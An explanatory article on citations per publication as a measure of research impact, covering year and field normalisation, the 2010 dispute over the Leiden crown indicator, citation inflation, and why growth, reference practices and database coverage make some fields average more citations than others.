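# Citations per Publication as a Measure of a Research Field's Impact, and Whether Highly Cited Papers Change Their Fields

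## What are citations per publication, and how are they used to judge a field?

Citations per publication is the average number of citations received by a set of papers, which can be those of a person, a journal, a university, a country or a whole field. Ranking companies, governments and research managers use it because it lets them compare sets of different sizes, and because a high average looks like evidence that other researchers found the work valuable. Scientometricians, who study science by measuring its literature, disagree about how good that evidence is, most sharply when the set is an entire field.

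### Counting citations

A citation is a mention of an earlier work in the reference list of a later one. A citation database catalogues publications and stores their reference lists. When a new paper enters the database, software matches the works in its reference list to existing records and adds one to the citation count of each matching record. Only these matched references, called linked references, are counted. For example, if a paper lists 40 works and the database has records for 28 of them, those 28 each gain a citation, while the other 12, perhaps books or government reports, gain none.

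A paper's citation count depends on the database. The three largest in common use are Web of Science, Scopus and Google Scholar, which Waltman (2015) compares in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*. Scopus covers nearly everything in Web of Science and much more, and tends to give higher counts. Google Scholar also includes theses, preprints and technical reports, with little quality control.

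Waltman illustrates the average with a research group that has published five papers, with 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations:

citations per publication = (14 + 12 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 30 / 5 = 6

Citations per publication has many other names, including mean citation rate, observed citation rate and C/P index. The journal impact factor is the same average for a journal's recent papers.

If the group now publishes a sixth paper that nobody cites, its total stays at 30 but its average drops to 5. This is why analysts usually decide beforehand which documents belong in the set. Editorials attract few citations, so counting them would lower the average of a researcher who edits a journal and occasionally writes one. Some analysts also leave out authors' citations to their own earlier work. Waltman reports that this makes very little difference to a country's average, but it can matter for a single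 researcher.

Time makes a larger difference, because citations accumulate and an average with no end date keeps rising. The Rosenberg Lab's *mean citations per publication* page tracks one publication record whose average was 0.33 in 1997, 65.7 in 2010 and 150.7 in 2025. Analysts therefore fix a citation window, the period after publication during which they count citations. To compare papers from 2005 with papers from 2010, they might count citations to the 2005 papers until the end of 2010 and citations to the 2010 papers until the end of 2015.

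In practice, the windows are often less even than that. For its university rankings, the company QS counts citations over six years to papers published in the first five of those years, according to its *Processing of citations and papers*. Papers from the first year have six calendar years to collect citations, while papers from the fifth have two.

### From library tool to performance measure

Citation indexing in science began as an aid to reading. In *Citation Indexes for Science*, the American information scientist Garfield (1955) proposed an index that would let researchers check whether anyone had criticised a paper before they relied on it. He modelled it on Shepard's Citations, a reference work that American lawyers had used since 1873, which lists the later decisions and publications that refer to each court case. He argued that an author who cites a paper is in effect indexing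 it from his own point of view, so reference lists could do the work of a large number of indexers.

To test the idea, Garfield took Hans Selye's 1946 article on the "general adaptation syndrome", a theory of how the body responds to stress, and checked the bibliographies of more than 500 later articles in the same journal. Twenty-three cited Selye. Garfield took this as a sign of strong influence and suggested that a historian could use such a list to measure an article's "impact factor", a term later applied to journals. He also noticed that several of the 23 listed Selye in the bibliography but never mentioned him in the text.

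Garfield's company, the Institute for Scientific Information, built the Science Citation Index, the forerunner of Web of Science. By the mid-1970s, Garfield, Malin and Small, in *Citation Data as Science Indicators*, described a file of about 3.5 million source items from 1961 to 1973, a scale that only computers made practical. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already used an early edition of the index in a 1965 study of how citations were spread over the literature as a whole. Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, highlights the study's most quoted result, that only about 1 per cent of the papers cited in a year received six or more citations in that year.

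Citation counts were used to study science before they were widely used to assess it. In *The Use of Multiple Indicators in the Assessment of Basic Research*, Martin (1996) recalls that before the mid-1970s only one or two analysts saw them as a way to assess scientists' performance. In 1978 he and John Irvine began to evaluate Britain's "big science" centres, which received about half of the Science and Engineering Research Council's spending on science. Budgets had stopped growing, so money for new areas had to come from old ones. Martin judged that peer review was good at identifying promising areas but much worse at identifying declining ones. Governments also wanted assurances from someone other than the scientists they funded.

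Averages of this kind are now routine. Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026) base 15 per cent of a university's score on the average number of citations its work receives, adjusted for subject. The underlying data include 188.7 million citations to 19.9 million publications, or about 9.5 each. The CWTS Leiden Ranking's *Indicators* (2025) also include average citations, both raw and adjusted, though its makers keep them off the main ranking page. The data company Clarivate publishes an expected citation rate for each of 22 broad fields, defined on its *Field Baselines* page as total citations divided by total papers. Some analysts also use the average to describe a whole field. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes AI safety research as highly cited "pound for pound", at 28 citations per article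 against 16 for AI research in general.

### Three meanings of impact

People who call a paper "high-impact" may mean that it received attention, that later researchers used it, or that it influenced the direction of its field.

Attention is the least demanding of these, since it requires only that other authors notice a paper and mention it. Use requires more, because later authors must apply a method, dataset or result from the paper in their own work. Influence on direction is the paper's effect on the questions, methods or results that later work takes up, compared with what would probably have happened without it. Influence is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe that alternative.

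A paper can get a great deal of attention but hardly any use, and have no influence on the direction of research. Suppose a team of hydrologists estimates that two billion people live with groundwater shortage. Over the next five years, 600 papers cite the estimate, nearly all in their opening sentence, to show that groundwater is worth studying. The researchers had already planned their experiments, and without this estimate they would have cited an older one from a UN agency and run the same experiments. Another team shows that a standard way of sampling wells gives false readings. Forty papers cite this finding, and laboratories change how they sample. The two papers average 320 citations, but almost all of those citations are to the groundwater estimate, which had no effect on the research that followed.

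Ranking companies tend to mix these meanings. Times Higher Education says citations identify research that has "stood out" (attention), that other scholars have "picked up and built on" (use), and that they have shared to "expand the boundaries of our understanding" (close to influence on direction). A single number can measure all three only if they rise and fall together, and whether they do is an empirical question.

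Martin distinguishes more carefully between a paper's quality, importance and impact. Quality is how well the authors did the work, importance is the influence it would have if scientists communicated perfectly, and impact is its "actual influence on surrounding research activities at a given time". He argues that citation counts come nearest to impact, but calls them only a "partial indicator" because the authors' fame, their employer and the habits of their field also affect the count. By his definition, a mistaken paper can have a large impact if it stimulates other work, and a good paper in a small, unpopular field can have little.

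The citation window also affects what a count measures. Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues (2016), in *Citations*, argue that citations in the first few years show who is taking part in current discussion at the research front. Lasting incorporation into a body of knowledge takes longer, and a short window mostly misses it. The research-evaluation specialist Giovanni Abramo puts more trust in citations, and holds that the total a publication has accrued by the end of its life ideally reflects its impact. But he concedes that policy-makers cannot wait decades for that total, so they use an early count as a proxy.

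### What changes when the set is a whole field

An analyst can judge a paper by comparing its citations with those of other papers from the same field and year. The analyst can judge a university by averaging these comparisons across its papers, so that a university with many biologists gains no advantage over one with many mathematicians. Analysts can't judge a whole field this way, because the method compares each paper only with others in its own field.

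Biochemistry papers average roughly ten times as many citations as mathematics papers, on Waltman's figures. If citations per publication measured impact directly, biochemistry would have ten times the impact of mathematics, which few people would accept. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field. But every field then averages exactly 1, however good its research, because its average is divided by itself. The corrected averages therefore cannot be used to compare the impact of different fields.

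One way round this is to compare a field with its neighbours, or with a larger field that contains it, assuming that their citation habits are similar. The result depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries, a problem that Leydesdorff and colleagues regard as unsolved. Their example is *Soziale Welt*, a German sociology journal. It belongs to sociology judging by the works its authors cite, but the papers that cite it come largely from German-language journals, including ones in political science, education and psychology. It could reasonably be grouped with either set of journals, and its standing would depend on the choice.

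Martin holds that a fair comparison of small research units with large ones needs some adjustment for size, and he lists citations per paper, publications per person and citations per unit of funding as measures that provide it. But Leydesdorff and colleagues point out that impact, taken literally, adds up, since two collisions have more impact than one. They mention a study by Bensman and Wilder in which chemistry professors' opinions of journals matched total citations better than impact factors. Suppose one field has 1,000 papers that average 20 citations, and another has 10,000 papers that average 10. The small field has twice as many citations per publication, but the large one has received five times as many citations in all. The average might matter to someone deciding where an extra grant would do most good, although it would be better to consider what the next paper would add. There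 is little reason to ignore the total when judging which field has mattered more to science.

### Three tests of fairness

Three tests help determine whether it is fair to conclude that one field has more impact than another because it has higher average citations per publication.

Papers being compared should have had similar opportunities to collect citations, whatever their merits. Even a small choice, such as which publication year to use, can reverse which field ranks higher. The Spanish science foundation FECYT publishes world averages for each field and year, drawn from Scopus. Papers from 2012 average 25.5 citations in ecology and 23.7 in food science, while papers from 2019 average 5.7 in ecology and 8.7 in food science.

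The average number of citations per publication may not represent the papers in a set. In Waltman's five-paper example, the average is 6, but no paper has close to 6 citations, and two papers received 26 of the 30 citations. Without the most cited paper, the average falls to 4. A field contains thousands of papers, which might make the average more stable or might only hide the same imbalance.

A citation count may not track influence accurately. In Garfield's first trial, some authors listed Selye but never discussed him. Comparisons between fields can tolerate some of this error. If citations without influence and influence without citation were equally common in every field, they would do little to change which field came out ahead. Martin warns against assuming that they are. He writes that the other things that affect citation counts may be large and may not be random, so an analyst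 cannot rely on them to cancel out in a big enough sample. Analysts therefore need evidence of how large these effects are.

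## How are citation counts corrected for the year of publication?

Papers gain citations as they age, so a raw average favours sets with older papers. Suppose papers from 2020 now average 20 citations and papers from 2024 average 4. Set A has 80 papers from 2020 and 20 from 2024, each with exactly the average for its year. Set B has 20 papers from 2020 and 80 from 2024, each with 25 per cent more citations than the average for its year.

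citations per publication of A = (80 × 20 + 20 × 4) / 100 = 16.8

citations per publication of B = (20 × 25 + 80 × 5) / 100 = 9.0

A's average is almost twice B's, even though every paper in B was cited more than a typical paper of its age and no paper in A was. A field that has grown quickly has the same disadvantage as B, because most of its papers are recent.

### Comparing each paper with its own year

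Year normalisation removes this advantage by comparing each paper with others from the same year. Waltman and van Eck (2013), in *A systematic empirical comparison of different approaches for normalizing citation impact indicators*, define a paper's normalised citation score as

score = c / e

where c is the number of citations the paper has received and e is its expected number, meaning the average for all papers from the same field and year. Despite its name, the expected number is not a forecast. A score of 1 means that the paper has as many citations as its contemporaries have on average. In the example, e is 20 for papers from 2020 and 4 for papers from 2024, so every paper in A scores 1.00 and every paper in B scores 1.25 (25/20 or 5/4).

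This works even when papers have citation windows of different lengths. Waltman and van Eck counted the citations that papers from 2007 to 2010 had received by the end of 2011. The oldest papers had a window of five calendar years and the newest had two, but each paper had the same window as the papers used to calculate its e.

Most indicators combine year normalisation with field normalisation, as this definition does. Field normalisation would set every field's average to 1, which removes the differences between fields. An analyst who wants to compare whole fields can instead calculate e from all the papers published in a year, whatever their field. This corrects for age but keeps the differences between fields.

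### Add first or divide first?

To judge a set of papers, an analyst has to combine their scores, and there are two obvious ways to do it. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies (CWTS) at Leiden University, which produces the Leiden Ranking, spent more than a decade using what it called its "crown indicator". Its technical name is CPP/FCSm, for citations per publication divided by the mean field citation score. It is the total number of citations divided by the total expected number:

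CPP/FCSm = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

The mean normalised citation score (MNCS) is the average of the papers' individual scores:

MNCS = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) / n

The results can differ a lot. Suppose two research groups each have an older paper with an expected count of 20 citations and a newer paper with an expected count of 4.

| | Citations to older paper | Citations to newer paper | CPP/FCSm | MNCS |
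|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 40 | 4 | 44/24 = 1.83 | (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 |
| Group Q | 20 | 8 | 28/24 = 1.17 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 |

Each group has one paper with twice the average citations for its year and one paper at the average, so the MNCS is the same for both. CPP/FCSm is much higher for group P, because doubling the citations of the older paper adds 20 to the total, while doubling those of the newer paper adds 4.

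*Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010) shows that CPP/FCSm is a weighted average of the ratios c/e. Each paper's weight is its expected count divided by the mean expected count of the set. Here the mean is 12, so the older paper has a weight of 20/12, or 1.67, which is five times the newer paper's weight of 4/12, or 0.33.

The same weighting affects sets that mix fields, and it could change a decision. Waltman and colleagues imagine a science faculty with 100 chemistry papers, expected to receive 5 citations each, and 100 physics papers, expected to receive 10 each. Both departments perform at the average, and the faculty can afford new equipment for one of them. The equipment would raise the chemists' citations from 500 to 900 or the physicists' from 1,000 to 1,600. The faculty's CPP/FCSm would rise to 1.27 if the chemists got the equipment and 1.40 if the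 physicists did, which favours physics. Its MNCS would rise to 1.40 if the chemists got it and 1.30 if the physicists did, which favours chemistry. Relative to what is normal in each field, the chemists would improve by 80 per cent and the physicists by 60 per cent.

CPP/FCSm can also reverse the order of two researchers when each adds a paper with the same actual and expected citations. Suppose one researcher's only paper has 3 citations where 1 was expected, and another's only paper has 12 where 6 were expected. Their scores are 3 and 2 by either formula. Each then publishes a paper that gets no citations where 2 were expected. By CPP/FCSm, the first researcher falls to 3/3 = 1 and the second to 12/8 = 1.5, so their order reverses. By the MNCS, they fall to 1.5 and 1, so their order stays the same. Waltman and colleagues call keeping the order in such cases consistency, and prove that the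 MNCS is the only consistent indicator that equals the ratio of average to expected citations when all the papers have the same expected count.

### The dispute of 2010

By the time CWTS published this proof, researchers were already criticizing its crown indicator. Opthof and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Caveats for the journal and field normalizations in the CWTS ("Leiden") evaluations*, called it "seriously flawed because one divides averages instead of averaging divides". Tobias Opthof was a heart researcher at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam. CWTS had assessed the center's scientists, and he had access to some of the underlying data.

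Opthof and Leydesdorff's main case was a professor of biomedical engineering with 65 articles. The CWTS figures, which here compared the articles with others in the same journals, put the professor at 0.58, well below the world average of 1. Opthof and Leydesdorff could not reproduce this exactly, because they counted citations later and included the professor's citations to earlier work. With their data, the CWTS formula gave 0.71. When they averaged the ratios instead, they got 0.91, with a standard error of 0.11, which is not significantly different from the world average. Changing the formula alone therefore raised the score from 0.71 to 0.91, a large difference for someone whose managers might read a low score as a warning.

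Opthof and Leydesdorff gave three reasons for preferring an average of ratios. They argued that adding before dividing violates the order of operations, that an average of ratios allows a test of statistical significance, and that all papers should have equal weight.

Van Raan, van Leeuwen and colleagues at CWTS replied in *Rivals for the crown* (2010). They correctly dismissed the argument about the order of operations, since that rule is a convention for reading formulas and gives no reason to choose one formula over another. They also pointed out that significance tests work with either indicator, and that CWTS had run them in many studies. They partly accepted the argument for equal weight. They saw no good reason to weight papers from different fields differently, and they planned to adopt the alternative method for that purpose. But they thought there could be a good reason to give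 very recent papers less weight, because these have had too little time for their citations to be informative.

In *CWTS crown indicator measures citation impact of a research group's publication oeuvre*, Henk Moed (2010) defended the older formula on different grounds. He had been main author on the papers that introduced it. He argued that a research group's papers belong to one programme and that other researchers cite a few of them as "flags" for the whole, so it should not matter whether 100 citations went to two papers or to ten. This is a reasonable view of how some groups earn citations, but it gives little support for using CPP/FCSm on larger sets such as a whole field, which is not one programme. Moed himself saw little sense in calculating a single index for a university, because its work is too diverse.

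Leydesdorff and Opthof (2010) replied in *Normalization, CWTS indicators, and the Leiden Rankings* that CWTS still published its graphs without error bars. They said that in the Amsterdam data, a researcher whom CWTS had placed exactly at the world average did not differ significantly from one in the top group. This complaint applies to either formula if the analyst reports only a single number.

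### How much difference the formula makes

CWTS then compared the indicators on real data in a second paper, *Towards a new crown indicator: An empirical analysis* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010). The paper calculated CPP/FCSm and two versions of the MNCS, one using all papers and the other leaving out those that had had less than a year to collect citations. The table gives the correlation of each version with CPP/FCSm, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

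| | Number compared | MNCS, all papers | MNCS, without the newest papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch chemistry research groups | 158 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Universities | 365 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Countries | 58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Journals | 8,423 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The choice of formula made little difference for universities and countries, because large sets contain enough papers of every age to limit the effect of the different weighting. Switzerland came first and the United States second by all three calculations. The choice mattered more for research groups, but leaving out the newest papers brought the two formulas' results closer together, which suggests that part of the disagreement came from noise in those papers' citation counts.

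### Papers too new to judge

A paper published in the past few months has an expected citation count close to zero, so one or two citations can give it a very high score. In one of the Dutch groups, which had only 15 publications, the highest-scoring paper had five citations. Its expected count was 0.45, so it scored about 11. Another of the group's papers had 21 citations but scored only 5.9, because it was two years older.

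Van Raan and colleagues examined a similar case in the Amsterdam data, a researcher with 53 publications and 349 citations. The researcher scored 0.78 by CPP/FCSm, clearly below average, but 1.28 by the MNCS, clearly above average. Most of the gap came from ten citations to three papers from 2006, the last year of the citation count. When the CWTS team counted citations for two more years, many of the extreme differences between the formulas disappeared.

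A single recent article can substantially raise even a large university's MNCS. In 2008 the University of Göttingen published an article that had received 3,489 citations by the end of that year. The article raised the university's MNCS to 1.66, compared with a CPP/FCSm of 1.06. When papers from 2008 were excluded, the university's MNCS was 1.10.

Waiting longer makes the scores more reliable. The CWTS empirical study measured how well the early citations of papers from 1999 predicted their total at the end of 2008. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.25 for citations received by the end of 1999, 0.59 by the end of 2000 and 0.83 by the end of 2002. In biochemistry and molecular biology, where citations arrive sooner and in larger numbers, the correlations were 0.55, 0.79 and 0.93. Scores after a three-year wait are therefore more reliable in biochemistry than in mathematics, so a single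 window for all fields is a compromise.

Calendar years are also a rough measure of age. Ioannidis, Boyack and Wouters (2016), in *Citation Metrics*, note that by March 2016 a paper from January 2015 had had 14 months to collect citations, while one from December 2015 had had three. Year normalisation compares both with the same average. Many journals also post papers online before assigning them to an issue, so a paper officially dated 2015 might have been available since 2013. These differences matter less as papers get older, because a few extra months become a smaller share of the time they have had to collect citations.

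### Why databases give one paper different scores

Several companies sell normalised scores based on the same ratio, c/e. Elsevier's is called field-weighted citation impact (FWCI), Clarivate's is category normalised citation impact (CNCI), and Digital Science's is the field citation ratio (FCR). The companies use different databases and differ in what they count.

| | Database | Citations counted | Papers used for comparison |
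|---|---|---|---|
| FWCI | Scopus | Publication year and the next three years | Same subject, year and document type |
| CNCI | Web of Science | All to date | Same subject, year and document type |
| FCR | Dimensions | All to date | Same subject and year |

Suppose a review article from 2015 had 24 citations in Scopus by the end of 2018, when similar reviews averaged 12, so its FWCI is 2.0. Its citations kept growing, but those of other reviews in its Web of Science category grew at a faster rate. It now has 60 citations there against an average of 40, so its CNCI is 1.5. In Dimensions it has 75 citations, and the average for all documents in its subject, including ordinary articles, is 25, so its FCR is 3.0. Reviews usually receive more citations than articles with new data, so comparing them with all documents raises their scores.

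These scores measure different things, so one university's FWCI is not directly comparable with another's CNCI. The FCR isn't available for papers less than two years old, which avoids some of the instability in very recent scores.

Subject categories cause further differences, because each company has its own, and many papers belong to more than one. In their theoretical paper, Waltman and colleagues consider a paper with 5 citations that belongs equally to two fields, with expected counts of 3 and 7. Its score is 1.00 if the expected counts are averaged first (5/5), but 1.19 if the two scores, 5/3 and 5/7, are averaged instead. They recommend averaging the scores, because the mean over all papers in all fields is then exactly 1.

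### Citation inflation

A citation from 1980 also came from a much smaller literature than one from 2010. In *The Memory of Science*, Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016) analysed about 837 million references in 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012. The number of publications grew by about 4 per cent a year and the average reference list by 1.8 per cent, so the number of references made each year doubled roughly every 12 years. They call this growth inflation, by analogy with prices. Because of it, a smaller share of papers went uncited. About 30 per cent of science papers from 1980 had no citations after five years, compared with roughly 10 per cent of those from 2005.

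Counting citations over a fixed period does not correct for the year of publication. In *Methods to account for citation inflation in research evaluation*, Petersen, Pan and colleagues (2019) counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A science paper from 1965 needed just under 100 to be in the top 1 per cent of its year, while one from 2000 needed 200. Comparing the raw counts would make the later paper look twice as successful, although both papers ranked equally high within their year.

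Dividing by e removes most of this difference, because the average for 2000 is higher as well. But it doesn't account for when papers of the same age were cited. Petersen and colleagues imagine two papers published in the journal *Research Policy* in 1974. One is cited once a year for its first 20 years, and the other once a year from 1994 to 2013. Both end up with 20 citations and the same c/e, even though the first paper's citations came from a literature less than half the size of the one that cited the second.

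Their solution is a deflator, which works like an adjustment of old prices to today's money:

deflated citations from year t = citations from year t × (papers published in 2010 / papers published in year t)

A new paper can cite an older one only once, so the number of new papers in a year is the maximum number of citations an older paper could gain that year. The count includes papers from the relevant research area, which in this example is management, business and economics. The paper with the earlier citations then has 78 deflated citations, and the other has 39.

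Pan and colleagues applied the method to 551 biologists and physicists. Deflation raised their total citations by 31 per cent on average, and by much more for researchers who started their careers earlier. Raw totals therefore disadvantage older generations in all-time rankings, even though their papers have had longer to collect citations.

But this deflator may correct too much. As a literature grows, it contains more papers that cite and more papers to be cited. If both grow at the same rate, a typical paper gains citations only because reference lists get longer. The thresholds for the top 1 per cent fit this explanation, since they doubled in 35 years. That is about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth in the length of reference lists and well below the growth in the number of papers. Lin and Hu (2023) also conclude that a deflator based on the number of papers overstates early citations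 and understates recent ones. They agree that some correction is necessary, but propose basing it on the growth of references. For an average over papers from the past ten years, inflation matters much less than the age of the papers, and c/e already corrects for most of it.

### Are normalised rankings free of age and field bias?

Dividing by the average gives every year and field a mean score of 1, but the scores might still be spread out differently. A score of 3 could then be rare in one year or field and common in another, which would make a ranking by c/e unfair near the top.

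Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, claimed that this does not happen. They took papers from 1999 in 14 disciplines, normalised each paper's citations by dividing them by the average for its discipline and year, and found that the distributions fell on almost the same curve. They then pooled the papers and ranked them. In a fair ranking, about 20 per cent of each discipline's papers should be in the top 20 per cent. The disciplines' shares had a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points when papers were ranked by raw citations, but only 1.15 when they were ranked by normalised citations, close to the 1.09 expected by chance.

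Radicchi and colleagues repeated the comparison across time, using haematology, neuroimaging and nuclear physics papers from 1990, 1999 and 2004. Haematology papers from 1990 averaged 41 citations, while those from 2004 averaged 16. But when they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year (c/e), the distributions again had nearly the same shape. If this were true for every field and year, c/e could be used to compare papers across all of science. They accepted the strange-looking result that an aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations had been more successful than a developmental biology paper with 100, though they added that it was not necessarily more important.

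*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) reported a larger test, covering about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields, and found many exceptions. A paper needed a normalised score above 2.36 to be in the top 10 per cent overall. If the claim were right, close to 10 per cent of each field's papers should have scored above 2.36. In 55 fields the share was below 9 or above 11 per cent, whereas chance would account for about 13 such fields. The share ranged from 7 per cent in crystallography to 14 per cent in the science of paper and wood. Fields with a high or low share among 1999 papers tended to have one among 1994 papers too, so the differences were not due to chance alone.

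Much of the disagreement came from papers with no citations, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with an expected 14. But an evaluator can't usually ignore uncited papers, since a group or field with many of them would look better than it is. The differences between fields also grew much larger when the window was shortened from ten years to three, and most evaluators use short windows.

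Vaccario, Medo and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying and suppressing ranking bias in a large citation network*, reached a similar conclusion using 18 million papers that the Microsoft Academic Graph database sorted into 19 broad fields. Rankings by c/e still had significant biases by both field and age. They proposed a score that subtracts the comparison group's average from a paper's citations and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely citations in the group vary. For the comparison group they used the 1,000 papers from the same field that were closest in age, which also avoids treating January and December papers as equally old. Their rankings were much less biased, but still not as balanced as a random draw would have been.

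All these tests rest on the assumption that a fair ranking would give each field and each year the same share of top papers. Waltman and colleagues question this for fields, because some may really have a few very influential papers and many minor ones, and forcing every field into the same shape would hide that. For this reason they continued to defend the MNCS even though they rejected universality. Ioannidis and colleagues similarly argue that fields have good and bad years, so a paper in the top 10 per cent of a year of major progress may be a more fundamental contribution than one in the top 1 per cent of a year when little happened. Year normalisation cannot show this because it sets the average of both years to 1.

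## Why do some fields average more citations per paper than others?

Papers of the same age receive very different numbers of citations in different fields, and much of this difference has causes other than the papers' quality or usefulness. Every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper, so a field's average depends partly on how many references its papers list.

### References given and citations received

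Suppose a field's papers cite only each other. Each paper has r linked references, and a share a(s) of them goes to papers s years old. The number of papers published each year grows at a steady rate g, so in s years it will be e^(gs) times what it is today.

Suppose the field publishes N papers this year. In s years it will publish N × e^(gs) papers, and these will give N × e^(gs) × r × a(s) references to this year's papers. Dividing by N gives the average number of citations that each of this year's papers will receive in that later year. Adding up all the years gives the lifetime average:

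lifetime citations per paper = r × Σ a(s)e^(gs)

where Σ means the sum over every age s.

A faster-growing field can average more citations per paper even if its papers are no better. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers this year, and each paper in the field gives 20 linked references, all to papers that are exactly three years old. If output stays constant, this year's papers will receive 20,000 citations in three years' time, or 20 each. If output doubles every two years, the field will publish about 2,830 papers in three years' time, and this year's papers will receive about 56,600 citations from them, or about 57 each. If output halves every two years, the average will be only about 7.

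The ages of the references matter too. If half the references are to papers one year old and half to papers five years old, their average age is still three years, and the field of constant size still averages 20 citations per paper. But the field that doubles every two years now averages about 71, because the field has had longer to grow by the time the older references are made. Yin and Wang (*The Time Dimension of Science*, 2017) derive a general relationship between the ages of references and the ages of citations, which also allows for changes in growth and in the length of reference lists.

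Growth raises the average for papers from a particular year, but not the average for all the papers a closed field has published. Every citation in such a field is also a reference from one of its papers, so the average number of citations per paper equals the average number of references, about 20, however fast the field grows. In the example with doubling, about 35 per cent of the papers are old enough to have their 57 citations and the rest have none, so the overall average is still about 20.

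The formula has no term for the quality of the papers. If every paper in a closed field became twice as useful, the average would not change unless authors also lengthened their reference lists or the field grew faster. A better paper can gain citations that would otherwise have gone to other papers in the field, so citations may help to compare papers within the field, but they are much less informative about the field as a whole.

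Real fields also exchange citations with others. For a field of constant size,

citations per paper = linked references given per paper − references to other fields per paper + citations from other fields per paper

If a field gives 20 linked references per paper, 4 of them to other fields, and receives 10 citations per paper from those fields, it averages 26 citations per paper, 16 from within the field and 10 from outside. The outside citations might show that the field is useful to others, but their number also depends on how large the other fields are relative to it. For example, if a neighbouring field publishes 100,000 papers a year and one in ten cites the field once, that adds 10 citations per paper to a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, but only 1 to a field that publishes 10,000.

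### How much does growth explain?

Few fields double every two years. Althouse, West and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time*, list 50 large fields, and the fastest-growing of them, pharmacology, grew by about 10 per cent a year. They studied journal impact factors, which count the citations made in one year to papers from the previous two. They showed that the average impact factor of a closed set of journals is the product of four quantities:

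average impact factor = growth × references per paper × recent share × coverage

Growth here means the number of papers published this year divided by the number published in the previous two years. The recent share is the proportion of references that are to work from those two years, and coverage is the proportion of those recent references that are to journals in the database. The table gives these figures for three fields in 2004.

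| | Molecular and cell biology | Mathematics | Sociology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average impact factor | 4.76 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Growth | 0.515 | 0.512 | 0.510 |
| References per paper | 45.8 | 18.5 | 50.8 |
| Recent share | 20.5% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Coverage | 80.3% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The four quantities explain most of the differences between fields, although their product doesn't exactly equal the impact factor because fields cite each other. Molecular biology's average was about 8.6 times that of mathematics. Its papers contained 2.5 times as many references, and the share of those references that were recent was 2.4 times as large. Better coverage multiplied the difference by only about 1.5, and growth had almost no effect. Molecular biology's average was also 6.7 times that of sociology, even though sociology papers contained more references, because less than a fifth of sociology's recent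 references went to journals in the database.

Across all the fields, coverage alone explained 46 per cent of the variation in average impact factors, the number of references 17 per cent, the recent share 8 per cent and growth less than 5 per cent. Most of the fields grew at similar rates, so growth could not explain much of the difference between them, even if it has a substantial effect on each field's average.

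The two-year window also limits the effect of growth. Althouse and colleagues' measure of growth is 0.5 for a field of constant size, and *Comparing journals from different fields of Science and Social Science* (2013) calculates that it is 0.654 for a field growing by 20 per cent a year. Even such rapid growth would raise the average impact factor by only 31 per cent. The difference would be larger over a longer window, because later citations come from a bigger literature.

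Growth varies more between narrow topics. In *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications*, Sjögårde and Didegah (2021) used citation links to sort papers into topics and compared more than 4,000 topics in eight disciplines. They counted the citations that papers from 2015 had received by March 2021, and measured each topic's growth by dividing its output in 2016–2018 by its output in 2013–2015.

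Sjögårde and Didegah found that papers in faster-growing topics received more citations in all eight disciplines they studied, even after controlling for the journal's impact factor and the number of authors and references. They compared topics whose growth ratios differed by 1, such as one that had doubled in three years and one that had stayed the same size. Among papers with more than three citations, the median was about 2.5 to 13 citations higher in the faster-growing topic, depending on the discipline. This association doesn't show whether growth led to more citations or whether good papers led to both growth and citations.

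### References that the database cannot count

Garfield suggested in 1979 that the length of a field's reference lists determined its "citation potential". Biochemistry papers had about 30 references and mathematics papers about 15, so he estimated that biochemistry had twice the citation potential. But a reference adds to a citation count only if it is linked to the paper it cites.

Marx and Bornmann (2014), in *On the causes of subject-specific citation rates in Web of Science*, compared seven broad research areas, using papers from five years between 1990 and 2010. The average number of references was similar in almost all of them, though somewhat lower in engineering, but the number of linked references (references to papers that are also in the database) varied widely. In 2000, humanities papers averaged 1.66 linked references and natural science papers averaged 16.87. Papers from 1990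 averaged 1.7 citations in the humanities and 24.7 in the natural sciences. Marx and Bornmann conclude that database coverage matters far more to these citation differences than the length of reference lists.

A low average in the humanities is therefore very weak evidence of low impact. A historian's article could transform the study of a war, but if other historians discuss it only in books that the database leaves out, its citation count will stay at zero.

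Marx and Bornmann's conclusion holds for very broad areas, but not for every pair of fields. Lehmann, Lautrup and Jackson (2009), in *Comment*, report that papers in molecular biology and biochemistry receive about six times as many citations as papers in mathematics, and attribute this entirely to referencing practices. That seems mostly right for those fields, since coverage had a fairly small effect there in Althouse and colleagues' figures. It would be the wrong explanation for the difference between molecular biology and sociology.

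*Measuring contextual citation impact of scientific journals* (Moed, 2009) combines the length of reference lists and database coverage in a measure called database citation potential. If a paper gives seven references and the database covers four of them, its citation potential is 7 but its database citation potential is 4. Moed applied this measure to papers in Scopus that cite a given journal, counting only their references to papers one to three years old, so the measure also reflects how quickly authors take up new work. The average was 2.86 for papers citing *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a mathematics journal, and 22.21 for papers citing *Molecular Cell*. On average, each paper citing *Molecular Cell* therefore gave nearly eight times as many references for recent papers in its field to compete for.

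Wider database coverage can raise or lower a field's average. A new journal adds references to papers already in the database, but it also adds its own papers, which may attract few citations. Bornmann, Marx and Barth (2013), in *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems*, note that Web of Science covers magazines such as *Forbes* and *Fortune* in its business category. Researchers seldom cite these magazines, which lowers the category's average and makes it easier for other business papers to rank highly within it.

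### The dilemma of field normalisation

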